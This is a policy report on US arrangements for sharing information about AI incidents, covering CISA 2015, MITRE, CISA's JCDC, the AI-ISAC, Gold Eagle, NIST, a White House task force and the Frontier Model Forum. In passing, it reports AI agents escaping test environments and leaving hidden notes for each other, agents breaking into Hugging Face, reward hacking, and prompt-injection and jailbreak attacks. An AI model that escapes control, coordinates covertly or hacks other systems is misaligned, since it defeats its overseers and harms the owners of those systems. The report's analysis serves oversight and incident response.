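A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" features of a cybersecurity threat, such as a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. A cybersecurity threat is any action involving a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the system or its data.

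A defensive measure is an "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. A filter that stops the bank's assistant from obeying hidden text would be one. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems or give unauthorized access to them, such as a program that breaks into the attacker's server.

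A hostile prompt fits these definitions well, though none of them mentions AI. The text on the web page shows how an attacker got past the bank's controls, and the page's address helps others recognize the attack. A description of the kinds of customer data that leaked also fits, because the Act covers the harm from an incident.

Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a chatbot to break its safety rules, are harder to classify. The Act excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service." This exclusion may apply if the chatbot writes something its provider forbids but no system or data is at risk. The provider could argue that it is describing a vulnerability instead, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability does not require harm to a system. That argument depends on whether a model's trained refusal counts as a security control, which the guidance does not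 address.

A poisoned dataset probably qualifies if an intruder altered the developer's files, because that damaged the integrity of stored data. The developer could share the altered examples and explain how the intruder inserted them. The case is weaker if the developer's software collected misleading text that someone had published on their own website. Nobody broke in, so the developer would have to show that the publisher was making an unauthorized effort to corrupt the model.

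Legal protection for sharing information about a stolen model depends on how it was stolen. If attackers broke into a developer's network and copied the model, the developer could describe how they entered and what they took. The guidance gives a similar example, in which an engineering company describes the types of files an intruder stole so that similar companies can prepare. Protection is less certain for distillation, because it involves sending a model many questions, often through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and training a competing model on the answers. If the only wrong is a breach of the developer's terms, the exclusion could apply, though it mentions only consumer terms and some of these customers are businesses.

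Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share threat information, takes a similar view. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

The Act covers misuse of AI more broadly than the playbook does. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The playbook fits such a case poorly if nobody attacked the model itself. Under the Act, Anthropic could still share the attackers' methods, because a threat to the victims' systems is enough. The guidance also says that if an attacker is using a cloud provider's rented servers, the provider may identify the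 victims so that someone can warn them. An AI developer is in much the same position.

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice with no attacker involved almost certainly falls outside the Act, because there is no unauthorized effort against a system and usually no security control to defeat. The same applies to a credit model that has become biased. The company may still tell others what happened, since the Act does not punish sharing outside its terms, but any legal protection would have to come from another source.

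The uncertainty about borderline cases may itself discourage sharing. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary co-written by Daniel and published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that companies do not know which AI issues the Act covers. It adds that the government's guidance still did not mention AI after a November 2025 update. CISA could fix part of this problem without Congress by adding a few AI examples to that guidance, but only Congress or the courts could settle the harder cases.

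### What MITRE's contract can and cannot do

Unlike the Act, MITRE's data sharing agreement gets its force from the consent of MITRE and the company that submits an incident. It can cover anything the two agree on, including malfunctions and biased models, and it doesn't expire if Congress fails to renew the Act in time. If MITRE broke a promise to keep the company's name secret, the company could sue.

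But the agreement binds only those who have signed it. If a customer sued the bank and obtained a court subpoena for MITRE's copy of the report, MITRE could not refuse simply because it had promised confidentiality. At most, the agreement could oblige MITRE to warn the bank in time to object. A regulator with authority over the bank could ask the bank directly for its records, and the agreement could not stop the regulator from using what it found.

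The Act would help with only some of this. Its limits on regulators apply to information shared with government, and companies must still cooperate with legally compelled federal investigations. DHS and DOJ also list no general protection against a plaintiff who asks the bank for its own logs. Even a company that reports to CISA should therefore assume that the underlying facts may be disclosed in a lawsuit.

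Companies that submit incidents to MITRE may also have some protection under the Act. The Act covers sharing between private organizations, and MITRE, as a private non-profit, appears to count as one. If the bank sent MITRE a qualifying indicator, it could probably claim protection from lawsuits over the sharing. The Act's protection against waiving privilege would not apply, so the bank should leave its lawyers' analysis out of the form.

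MITRE offers to remove sensitive details after it receives a report, but the Act requires the sender to remove irrelevant personal information before sharing it. A bank that left customers' names in a report for MITRE to delete could therefore lose the Act's protection while keeping its contractual protection.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. Since then, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, each time in a government funding law. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of the two lapses from CISA's guidance, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) identifies the latest extension as Public Law 119-103.

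| Period | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | Congress missed the deadline, and a government shutdown began |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force | The law that reopened the government extended the Act |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | Congress missed the new deadline |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | A second funding law extended it |
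| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | A stopgap law approved on September 2 extended it |

In early December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11. If it expires, companies may still share information, and Bureaucracy Times notes that only new activity would lose the protections. A report the bank sent in November would still be protected, but a follow-up sent on December 12 might not be.

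The first two lapses may not have left a permanent gap in protection. The law firm Wiley reports in Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that the February 2026 extension applied retroactively from September 30, 2025. If so, companies that shared information during either lapse may have regained their protection afterward, but they could not have counted on this at the time. A lawyer advising the bank in October 2025, for example, would have had to treat the protections as gone.

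### Did sharing fall?

CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who estimated that the Act's expiry would cause "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction" in the flow of threat information. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for lawmakers, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), warns that companies may share less and that the market for security services provided by one company to another could collapse.

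Nothing like this seems to have happened during the first, six-week lapse. Computer Weekly reported that the effect on sharing appeared limited. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) also found that sharing continued, though companies had to reassess the risks. In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He runs a sharing organization and supports renewal, so he has little reason to play down the harm.

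But nobody has published a count of what companies shared before and during the lapses. Even figures from Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's system for exchanging indicators between computers, would show little about company sharing, because most of its indicators come from government agencies. Six weeks is also a short time for an effect to appear. Companies with existing contracts and trusted contacts could keep sharing while they waited for Congress, and they may have expected it to restore the protections retroactively.

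A slower effect is more plausible. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That could matter especially for AI, since AI developers and the companies that use their models have had less time than banks or security firms to build sharing arrangements. This loss is hard to measure because the figures don't drop when a company never joins a program. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, but he blamed cuts to staff and funding, which renewing the Act would not reverse.

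### The dispute over renewal

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defense bill. They argued that advanced AI can find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders must also share information faster, and that defenders will do so only if they are sure of their legal position (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups represent companies that benefit from the protection, and the limited effect of the first lapse weakens their claim that faster sharing depends on it. They have a stronger case on long-term planning, because a company is unlikely to build a new sharing program around a law that may expire in a few weeks.

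*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), offers some independent support. Multiple experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge for defenders who use AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts in the study were also concerned that uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, and that a law older than generative AI makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI. On November 12, the White House's AI task force discussed the related problem of how to encourage critical industries to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

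The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support one only if it bans federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mostly to CISA's past work on online disinformation, not to how companies exchange threat indicators. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same abbreviation. CNAS reports that Paul has also sought to remove the Act's liability protections, which would take away much of its value to companies.

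Privacy was a bigger concern when Congress debated the original law, because critics feared that companies would give the government too much personal information. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews have not found personal information shared in violation of the Act. AI logs could revive the issue because they can include personal information that people tell chatbots, which rarely appears in lists of hostile network addresses.

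Renewal otherwise has broad support. The House passed a defense bill in July with a ten-year extension, and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration want a straightforward renewal. The Senate's version lacks the extension, so negotiators would have to add it. Starks notes that new leadership of Paul's committee could change the outlook in 2027, but the Act expires before then. Peters is retiring, but Roll Call reports that Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsors his bill to extend the Act for ten years without changes.

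An unchanged renewal would solve the problem of repeated deadlines but leave companies unsure whether the law protects sharing information about jailbreaks and distillation. Daniel has suggested renewing the current text for a medium term to give lawmakers time to update the definitions. CNAS proposes that the new version explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. Both proposals concern hostile activity, so a company describing a malfunction would still depend mainly on a contract for protection.

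## The AI-ISAC proposal and the White House AI task force

Since CISA published the playbook in January 2025, the Trump administration has proposed an information sharing center for AI, launched a clearinghouse for software flaws and convened a White House task force that is working on incident reporting. There is no public sign that any of these newer bodies was accepting reports of AI incidents by early December 2026. A bank that wants to warn the federal government about an attack on its AI assistant can still send a completed checklist to the JCDC, which remains the obvious place to report. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the playbook came out, so the JCDC may have fewer people to read reports.

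### The AI-ISAC

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the center is meant to spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads the work of setting it up, with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

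The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. A bank, a hospital and a power company may all use the same language model, but a warning sent through the financial industry's center may never reach the other two. A center for AI could reach all three. It would also put customers, suppliers and competitors in one group. Lucas, a participant in one of CISA's exercises, gave that mix as a reason companies hold back information.

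Officials have not settled who could join. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert everyone else. The bank would then receive warnings but would need another way to submit its own report. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes a broader channel for agencies and companies to share AI-related threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports. That version would do much of what the JCDC already does.

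It is also unclear who would run the center. Members normally run an ISAC themselves, which lets a company warn its peers without telling the government. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, said on February 3, 2026, that officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. The choice would affect the bank's legal position, because some protections under the 2015 Act apply only once information reaches a government body.

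At that point the AI-ISAC existed only as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, and Andersen knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups, and to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't later feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group". But the leading AI developers already shared information through the Frontier Model Forum. The longer the government takes, the more its center will have to offer before those companies see a reason to use a second channel. More than 16 months after the Action Plan, there is no public sign that the center has opened.

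### Staff and partnerships at CISA

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. In June, Cybersecurity Dive reported more than a thousand departures, including many experts in fields such as AI security. The Daily Herald quoted an internal November memo in which the acting director described "an approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the agency "in tatters" and said that nearly all its senior career officials had left and that it had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office.

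The administration's budget proposal for the following year would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs. CISA has told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. Filling all of those posts would replace only about a third of the people who left.

These figures cover the whole agency and don't show how many people still work on the JCDC or what has happened to its contracts, so the effect on AI incident sharing is hard to measure. The most direct evidence comes from an anonymous industry source, who told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source also thought that CISA's employees had become less free to work with industry. One person's account is weak evidence, but the complaint matters because the clearest benefit of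 CISA's first AI exercise in 2024 was that companies and officials learned whom to contact, and that knowledge goes out of date when the contacts leave.

CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026. Other agencies got initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, but CISA did not. Its analysts may therefore have had less experience with what such a model can do than analysts at those agencies, which would matter when they had to judge whether one had carried out a reported attack.

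The cuts may not explain all of CISA's weaknesses. According to Axios, some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness at securing critical infrastructure before 2025, and an industry source described many of the remaining employees as experienced. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that Andersen wanted people who could "pivot from day to day". Generalists suit an agency with limited resources, and AI attacks cross industries. But a generalist may need help to interpret a malicious prompt or a model's logs, and CISA has fewer AI specialists to provide it.

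In July 2026 CISA established ANCHOR-CI, an advisory framework meant to expand information sharing, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, under which officials and infrastructure operators had met since 2006. Andersen said that the council's charter had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and that some operators had no clear place in it. In February, Andersen had said that the replacement would allow working groups on particular topics, such as industrial control equipment and undersea cables. CISA could presumably add one on AI. That group would be a good place to discuss how companies should report attacks, but a bank with an intruder in its systems would still need the JCDC.

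### NIST's two workstreams

The Action Plan also asked the US standards agency NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry so that incident response teams' standards, procedures and equipment would take AI into account. At the workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon announced that the agency would begin with two workstreams.

One will update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. NIST adopted the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as its working definition, so companies should be able to use the same test when following NIST's guidance and when deciding whether to write to the JCDC. Raunak and Cihon also asked whether NIST's general guide to incident response was already sufficient, and whether AI incidents were any different. The playbook's checklist has few AI-specific items, which suggests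 that most of the general guide will still apply.

The other workstream will recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, which the playbook mostly leaves out. NIST's examples include a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, a model making things up, an operational failure in critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. NIST may limit this work to certain harms, particularly those to national security and public safety, in which case a biased credit model might get no more attention from NIST than from CISA.

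It will sometimes be hard to decide which workstream an incident belongs to. NIST treats model theft as an attack on AI, but lists distillation as misuse when someone uses it to train an uncensored copy of a model. A developer that noticed thousands of suspicious queries might not know for weeks which of the two was happening.

NIST invited speakers from MITRE, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, the Frontier Model Forum and Japan's AI Safety Institute, among others. The published speaker list includes nobody from CISA, which is surprising because NIST had borrowed CISA's definition, though CISA may still have attended. One panel discussed who should be responsible for responding to incidents involving AI agents. The panelists included Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

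Raunak and Cihon's slides give no completion dates. Both workstreams are meant to produce guidance, so a company that followed NIST's advice would still need somewhere else to report an incident.

### The June order and Gold Eagle

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal networks. It also required CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could include advanced AI models where appropriate.

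Andersen presented the order as evidence that CISA still had a leading role. He told a conference that month that a search for the agency's name would find it "all over that executive order", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The order mentions CISA in five places, but the agency leads only the work on civilian networks and security tools. It shares responsibility with the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) for testing the hacking abilities of new models, and other officials need only consult or coordinate with it on the rest.

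The rest includes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the order assigned to the Treasury. According to Axios, a draft in May already gave CISA a coordinating role, a step down from its central position in finding and warning about exploitable flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to help AI developers and essential services share information about flaws found by advanced AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Participants are supposed to avoid duplicating one another's searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first.

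Gold Eagle might have helped with the missing check in Ray, the software exploited in the ShadowRay attacks. A clearinghouse could have examined the dispute over whether the missing check was a flaw and told users to take it seriously. But the order assigns Gold Eagle to handle flaws and patches, and doesn't mention reports of what intruders did. It is also aimed at ordinary software. If a bank's AI assistant follows instructions in hidden text because of how its model behaves, there may be no patch for Gold Eagle to distribute.

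When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would manage it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies would want these answers before sharing details of an unfixed flaw. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

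### The October guidance

CISA's most substantial recent work on AI incidents is the voluntary guidance it issued in October 2026 with the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (apparently CAISI renamed). The agencies wrote the guidance after AI agents escaped from test environments that summer.

Much of the advice is about preventing and noticing escapes. As Johnson describes it, companies should monitor their test environments with outside tools and look for hidden notes that agents may have left for one another. They should have both people and AI systems test the controls, and have independent auditors check the results. They should also decide in advance when to shut down a test or a model, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

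Incident sharing depends on detection because a company cannot report an escape it has missed. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people could not read so much data. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. Those figures are speculative, but if they are close, a depleted CISA could not examine every case by hand and would need developers to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

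The guidance is good evidence that CISA has not withdrawn from AI security. It also extends CISA's work beyond the playbook, whose checklist is written for incidents caused by an attacker. But the guidance recommends notifying the government without requiring it, so it will lead to more reports only if companies choose to follow it.

### The White House task force

Trump announced the task force on October 4, 2026, and named it the "Super Intelligence Force" after his preferred name for AI. Its task is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Trump also wanted it to address AI's security risks without weakening the country's competitive position.

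Jay Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, is a vice chair. At the first official meeting, on October 15, members adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for their work, ending in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that they also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

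According to EconoTimes, the task force has three subcommittees, which deal with incident reporting and response, the private companies that operate infrastructure, and law enforcement. Because the same task force handles both reporting and law enforcement, a developer whose agent broke into another company might hesitate to report it, particularly since the June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI for illegal hacking.

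CISA has had no visible part in any of this. Geller reported in November that the administration had left the agency out of its public discussions of the task force, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Their concern is reasonable because CISA has spent years dealing with these companies, many of which run hospitals, water systems or small utilities and have little other contact with national security officials. The task force has only four months, and it would need time to find the right people at each company. CISA may still be advising it in private, but a company deciding whom to call would have no way of knowing that.

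In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) promoted a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort", and Andersen had insisted in June that CISA would have "a foot" in every major part of the government's AI security work. Both statements are compatible with the critics' worry, because several agencies can contribute to a policy while companies remain unsure which one to tell about an attack.

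On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage critical industries, such as banking, energy and emergency services, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". This account comes from an administration spokesperson cited in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune. Michael also described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

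The two discussions concerned companies in different positions. A bank that suffers an AI-powered attack is a victim, and may stay quiet because a regulator or customer could use its account against it. Legal protection might persuade it to report the attack. A developer whose agent attacks someone else is closer to the cause. Reuters noted that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A reporting deadline would probably do more than legal protection to get developers to disclose such incidents.

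The administration has not announced a decision on either subject, or said whether the developers' standards would be compulsory, what would count as a safety incident or who would receive the reports. The spokesperson's summary suggests that members understand why companies keep quiet, but Congress would have to pass any broad new protection from lawsuits, and it has had difficulty even renewing the 2015 Act.

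### Effects on the JCDC channel

| Body | Who leads it | Subject | Known intake in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | CISA | Cyber threats, including attacks on AI systems | Incident reports from partners and others |
| AI-ISAC | DHS, perhaps with industry | Threats to AI security | None; still a proposal |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury under the June order; daily operator unnamed at launch | Software vulnerabilities | Vulnerability findings |
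| White House task force | Jay Clayton | Policy on AI risk, including incident reporting | None |
| NIST workstreams | NIST, including its AI center | Guidance on attacks, misuse and malfunctions | None |

None of these bodies is ready to replace the JCDC. The task force comes closest to having that power, because standards for developers' incident reports would have to name a recipient, and the task force could choose the Commerce Department, the NSA or a new office. The JCDC might then continue to hear from banks and security firms while the most serious reports from AI developers went elsewhere. That would be a loss, because one of the JCDC's advantages over MITRE's channel is that it can ask a developer about an incident reported by one of the developer's customers.

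Gold Eagle is the most likely source of duplication. The playbook directs anyone with an unpublished demonstration of an attack to CISA's vulnerability page, and Gold Eagle also seeks reports of unfixed flaws. A researcher could reasonably send the same flaw to both, or assume that a report to one would be passed to the other. CISA is helping the Treasury with Gold Eagle, so the two agencies could agree to share one form, but they would need to do so before companies got used to choosing between the two channels.

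The AI-ISAC could either duplicate the JCDC or supply it with reports. If DHS built another government inbox for incident reports, companies would have more paperwork and the evidence would be split between inboxes. A member-run center could be more useful because it could accept a bank's incident report, remove the bank's name and pass the rest to CISA, which could warn victims outside the membership. The financial industry's ISAC can already do this for banks, but AI developers have no ISAC of their own.

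Some of this depends on which agency the government puts in charge of AI security. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, argued that CISA was the best choice because it already managed eight of the 16 existing sectors and had experience with problems that span several of them. The designation could also give AI companies free incident response services and threat intelligence, a more tangible reward for cooperation than the playbook offers. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expected any attempt to name a lead agency to start a turf war. The Treasury's control of Gold Eagle and the Commerce Department's work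 on AI standards suggest CISA would not get the role easily.

Malfunction reports would still have no clear destination. NIST is writing guidance on malfunctions, and the task force has discussed reports of developers' safety incidents, but neither has opened a reporting channel. If the bank's assistant gave customers dangerous advice and no attacker was involved, the playbook would not cover the event, Gold Eagle would have no software flaw to fix, and an AI-ISAC devoted to security threats might not want the report. MITRE's incident form would probably be the bank's best option among the confidential channels already open.

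## How frontier developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

The companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, also share safety information directly with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All the members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, two months after CISA published its playbook.

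Like MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, but the companies that exchange information through it also run it. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each of the six member companies has a seat on the board, and operating revenue in 2025 was $3 million. That would pay for only a small staff, so the members probably do most of the analysis themselves. These developers are mostly absent from MITRE's Secure AI project.

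### The agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on March 28, 2025, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to determine what competitors could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only members may take part. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can presumably withhold a discovery without breaking the agreement.

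| Category | The Forum's examples | Closest match in CISA's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model fail | The checklist's vulnerability items; CISA's page for unpublished flaws |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, cyber threat indicators | The checklist's parts on detection and attribution |
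| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously | None |

If one member finds a prompt that makes its model ignore its safety training, it can send the prompt to the other five to try on their own models, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. A member might also report a threat, such as somebody using stolen staff passwords to reach the servers that hold its model. The others could then search their logs for the intruder's network addresses.

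A capability of concern is different because it involves no attack. A member might test an unreleased model and find that it can take over a company's network without human help. That result falls outside the playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, and the checklist doesn't cover it. But other developers may be only months away from the same capability, and a warning gives them time to test for it and prepare safeguards.

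The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A member that receives a set of jailbreaks may use them to test its own model, to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, or to plan its response to an attack. It may not use a rival's test results to design a competing product. The Traffic Light Protocol controls only who may see a warning. Limits on use are harder to enforce, because a researcher who has learned what a competitor's model can do will still know it when planning their own company's next model. The Forum has not explained how it checks that members comply.

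Nor has it said whether it removes the sender's name. With six members, that would hide little anyway.

### What the members have shared

The first recorded exchanges took place before the agreement, when the Forum briefed researchers at member companies on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. This material was already public, so the briefings helped by getting it quickly to the people who could act on it.

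On February 16, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection is more useful than a single jailbreak because a developer can run the whole set against each new version of its model. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. These prompts are questions about biology or cybersecurity that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but gave no example.

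The most specific account is a news report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that a model copied this way can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). But distillation also costs the developers business, so their cooperation against it does not show that they would be equally open about a failure that embarrassed only one of them.

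From these accounts, the members seem to share mainly attack methods, tests and defenses. None of the accounts describes an incident with a date, a victim and an explanation of what went wrong. The agreement also would not cover many malfunctions. A chatbot that encourages one user's delusions, for example, probably falls outside all three categories, because the agreement focuses on large-scale harm.

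### Why the Forum stays out of mandatory reporting

According to its slides for NIST's May workshop, the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. A member that must report an incident to an authority has to do so separately. The Forum worries that telling another company about a flaw could accidentally trigger a duty to report it.

Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the duty to report on facts about the event, such as the harm it caused and when the developer learned of it. Sharing would then not affect whether a report was due. It would still leave a record of what the company knew and when, so some lawyers would remain cautious.

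The Forum also argues that near misses and early warning signs belong mostly in voluntary channels, because a legal duty broad enough to cover them would discourage sharing and overwhelm authorities with minor reports. The concern about volume is reasonable, but relying on voluntary reports leaves the government dependent on developers' goodwill for the earliest warnings. The Forum also objects to short deadlines, worrying that companies will have to explain an incident before they have found the cause. This objection is easier to address, because a law could require a brief first notice and allow corrections later, much as CISA accepts reports of suspicious but unconfirmed activity.

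Forum members also talk to the government individually, including through NIST's AI center, and Meserole described all these channels as complements to the industry ISACs. He advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, since building on trusted relationships would be faster. That advice would favor the Forum over the proposed AI-ISAC as the place where developers exchange warnings, at least in the short term.

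Three Forum members are planning a separate body that might deal with reporting, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that it would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models and certifying auditors. The reports do not specify its enforcement powers. Keeping this body separate from the Forum would fit the Forum's own advice, because engineers could discuss a jailbreak at the Forum without speaking to the organization that judges their employer.

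### Who is left out

Six companies can build trust more easily than a larger group can, but if only they know about a jailbreak, other developers remain exposed to it. SpaceXAI, for example, was not among the members that Meserole listed in June. To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of safety work, and that it intends to contribute.

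A very large company that only runs other firms' models might qualify under the phrase "deploy at scale", but a bank with one AI assistant probably would not. If hidden text on a web page tricked that assistant, the bank could tell the model's developer, which could warn the Forum's other members. The bank might later benefit from a safer model without learning that the Forum had helped. However, the bank controls some of the remedies, such as limiting which customer records the assistant can open, and other banks would not hear about those through the Forum.

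The Forum responds that a narrow group works better. By concentrating on a few severe risks, it can bring together the teams that build the defenses without sending them many marginal reports. This is convincing for jailbreaks, which developers can address by retraining a model, but less so for failures that depend on how a customer has connected the model to other systems. The Forum accepts that the group should grow. In February it announced plans for a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it said it was exploring how to share with governments. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's page on the channel, lists no announcement after the May brief and names no new participant.

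Outsiders also have little information for judging the results. The annual report gives the Forum's revenue but not the number of exchanges, and the Forum has not published the agreement. One participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell how the agreement would be enforced, "if at all". They still thought the Forum could be valuable, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers show other developers sensitive work even if they would not approve its publication.

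The Forum's partial reply is that some of what members exchange would be dangerous if made public, as a working jailbreak that extracts weapons advice surely would be. The Forum has promised to say more about its resources and what it has learned. That would help, but a count of the shared flaws that members have fixed would be better evidence than another list of categories.

### Antitrust limits

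The Forum's members compete with one another, whereas MITRE and CISA can receive information from rival companies without competing with them. Every exchange between Forum members therefore has to satisfy antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without further inquiry, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

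An exchange of jailbreaks would probably pass that test. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that courts would allow. Felstead's example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They used only models already on the market, possibly because sharing unreleased ones seemed legally riskier, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models private.

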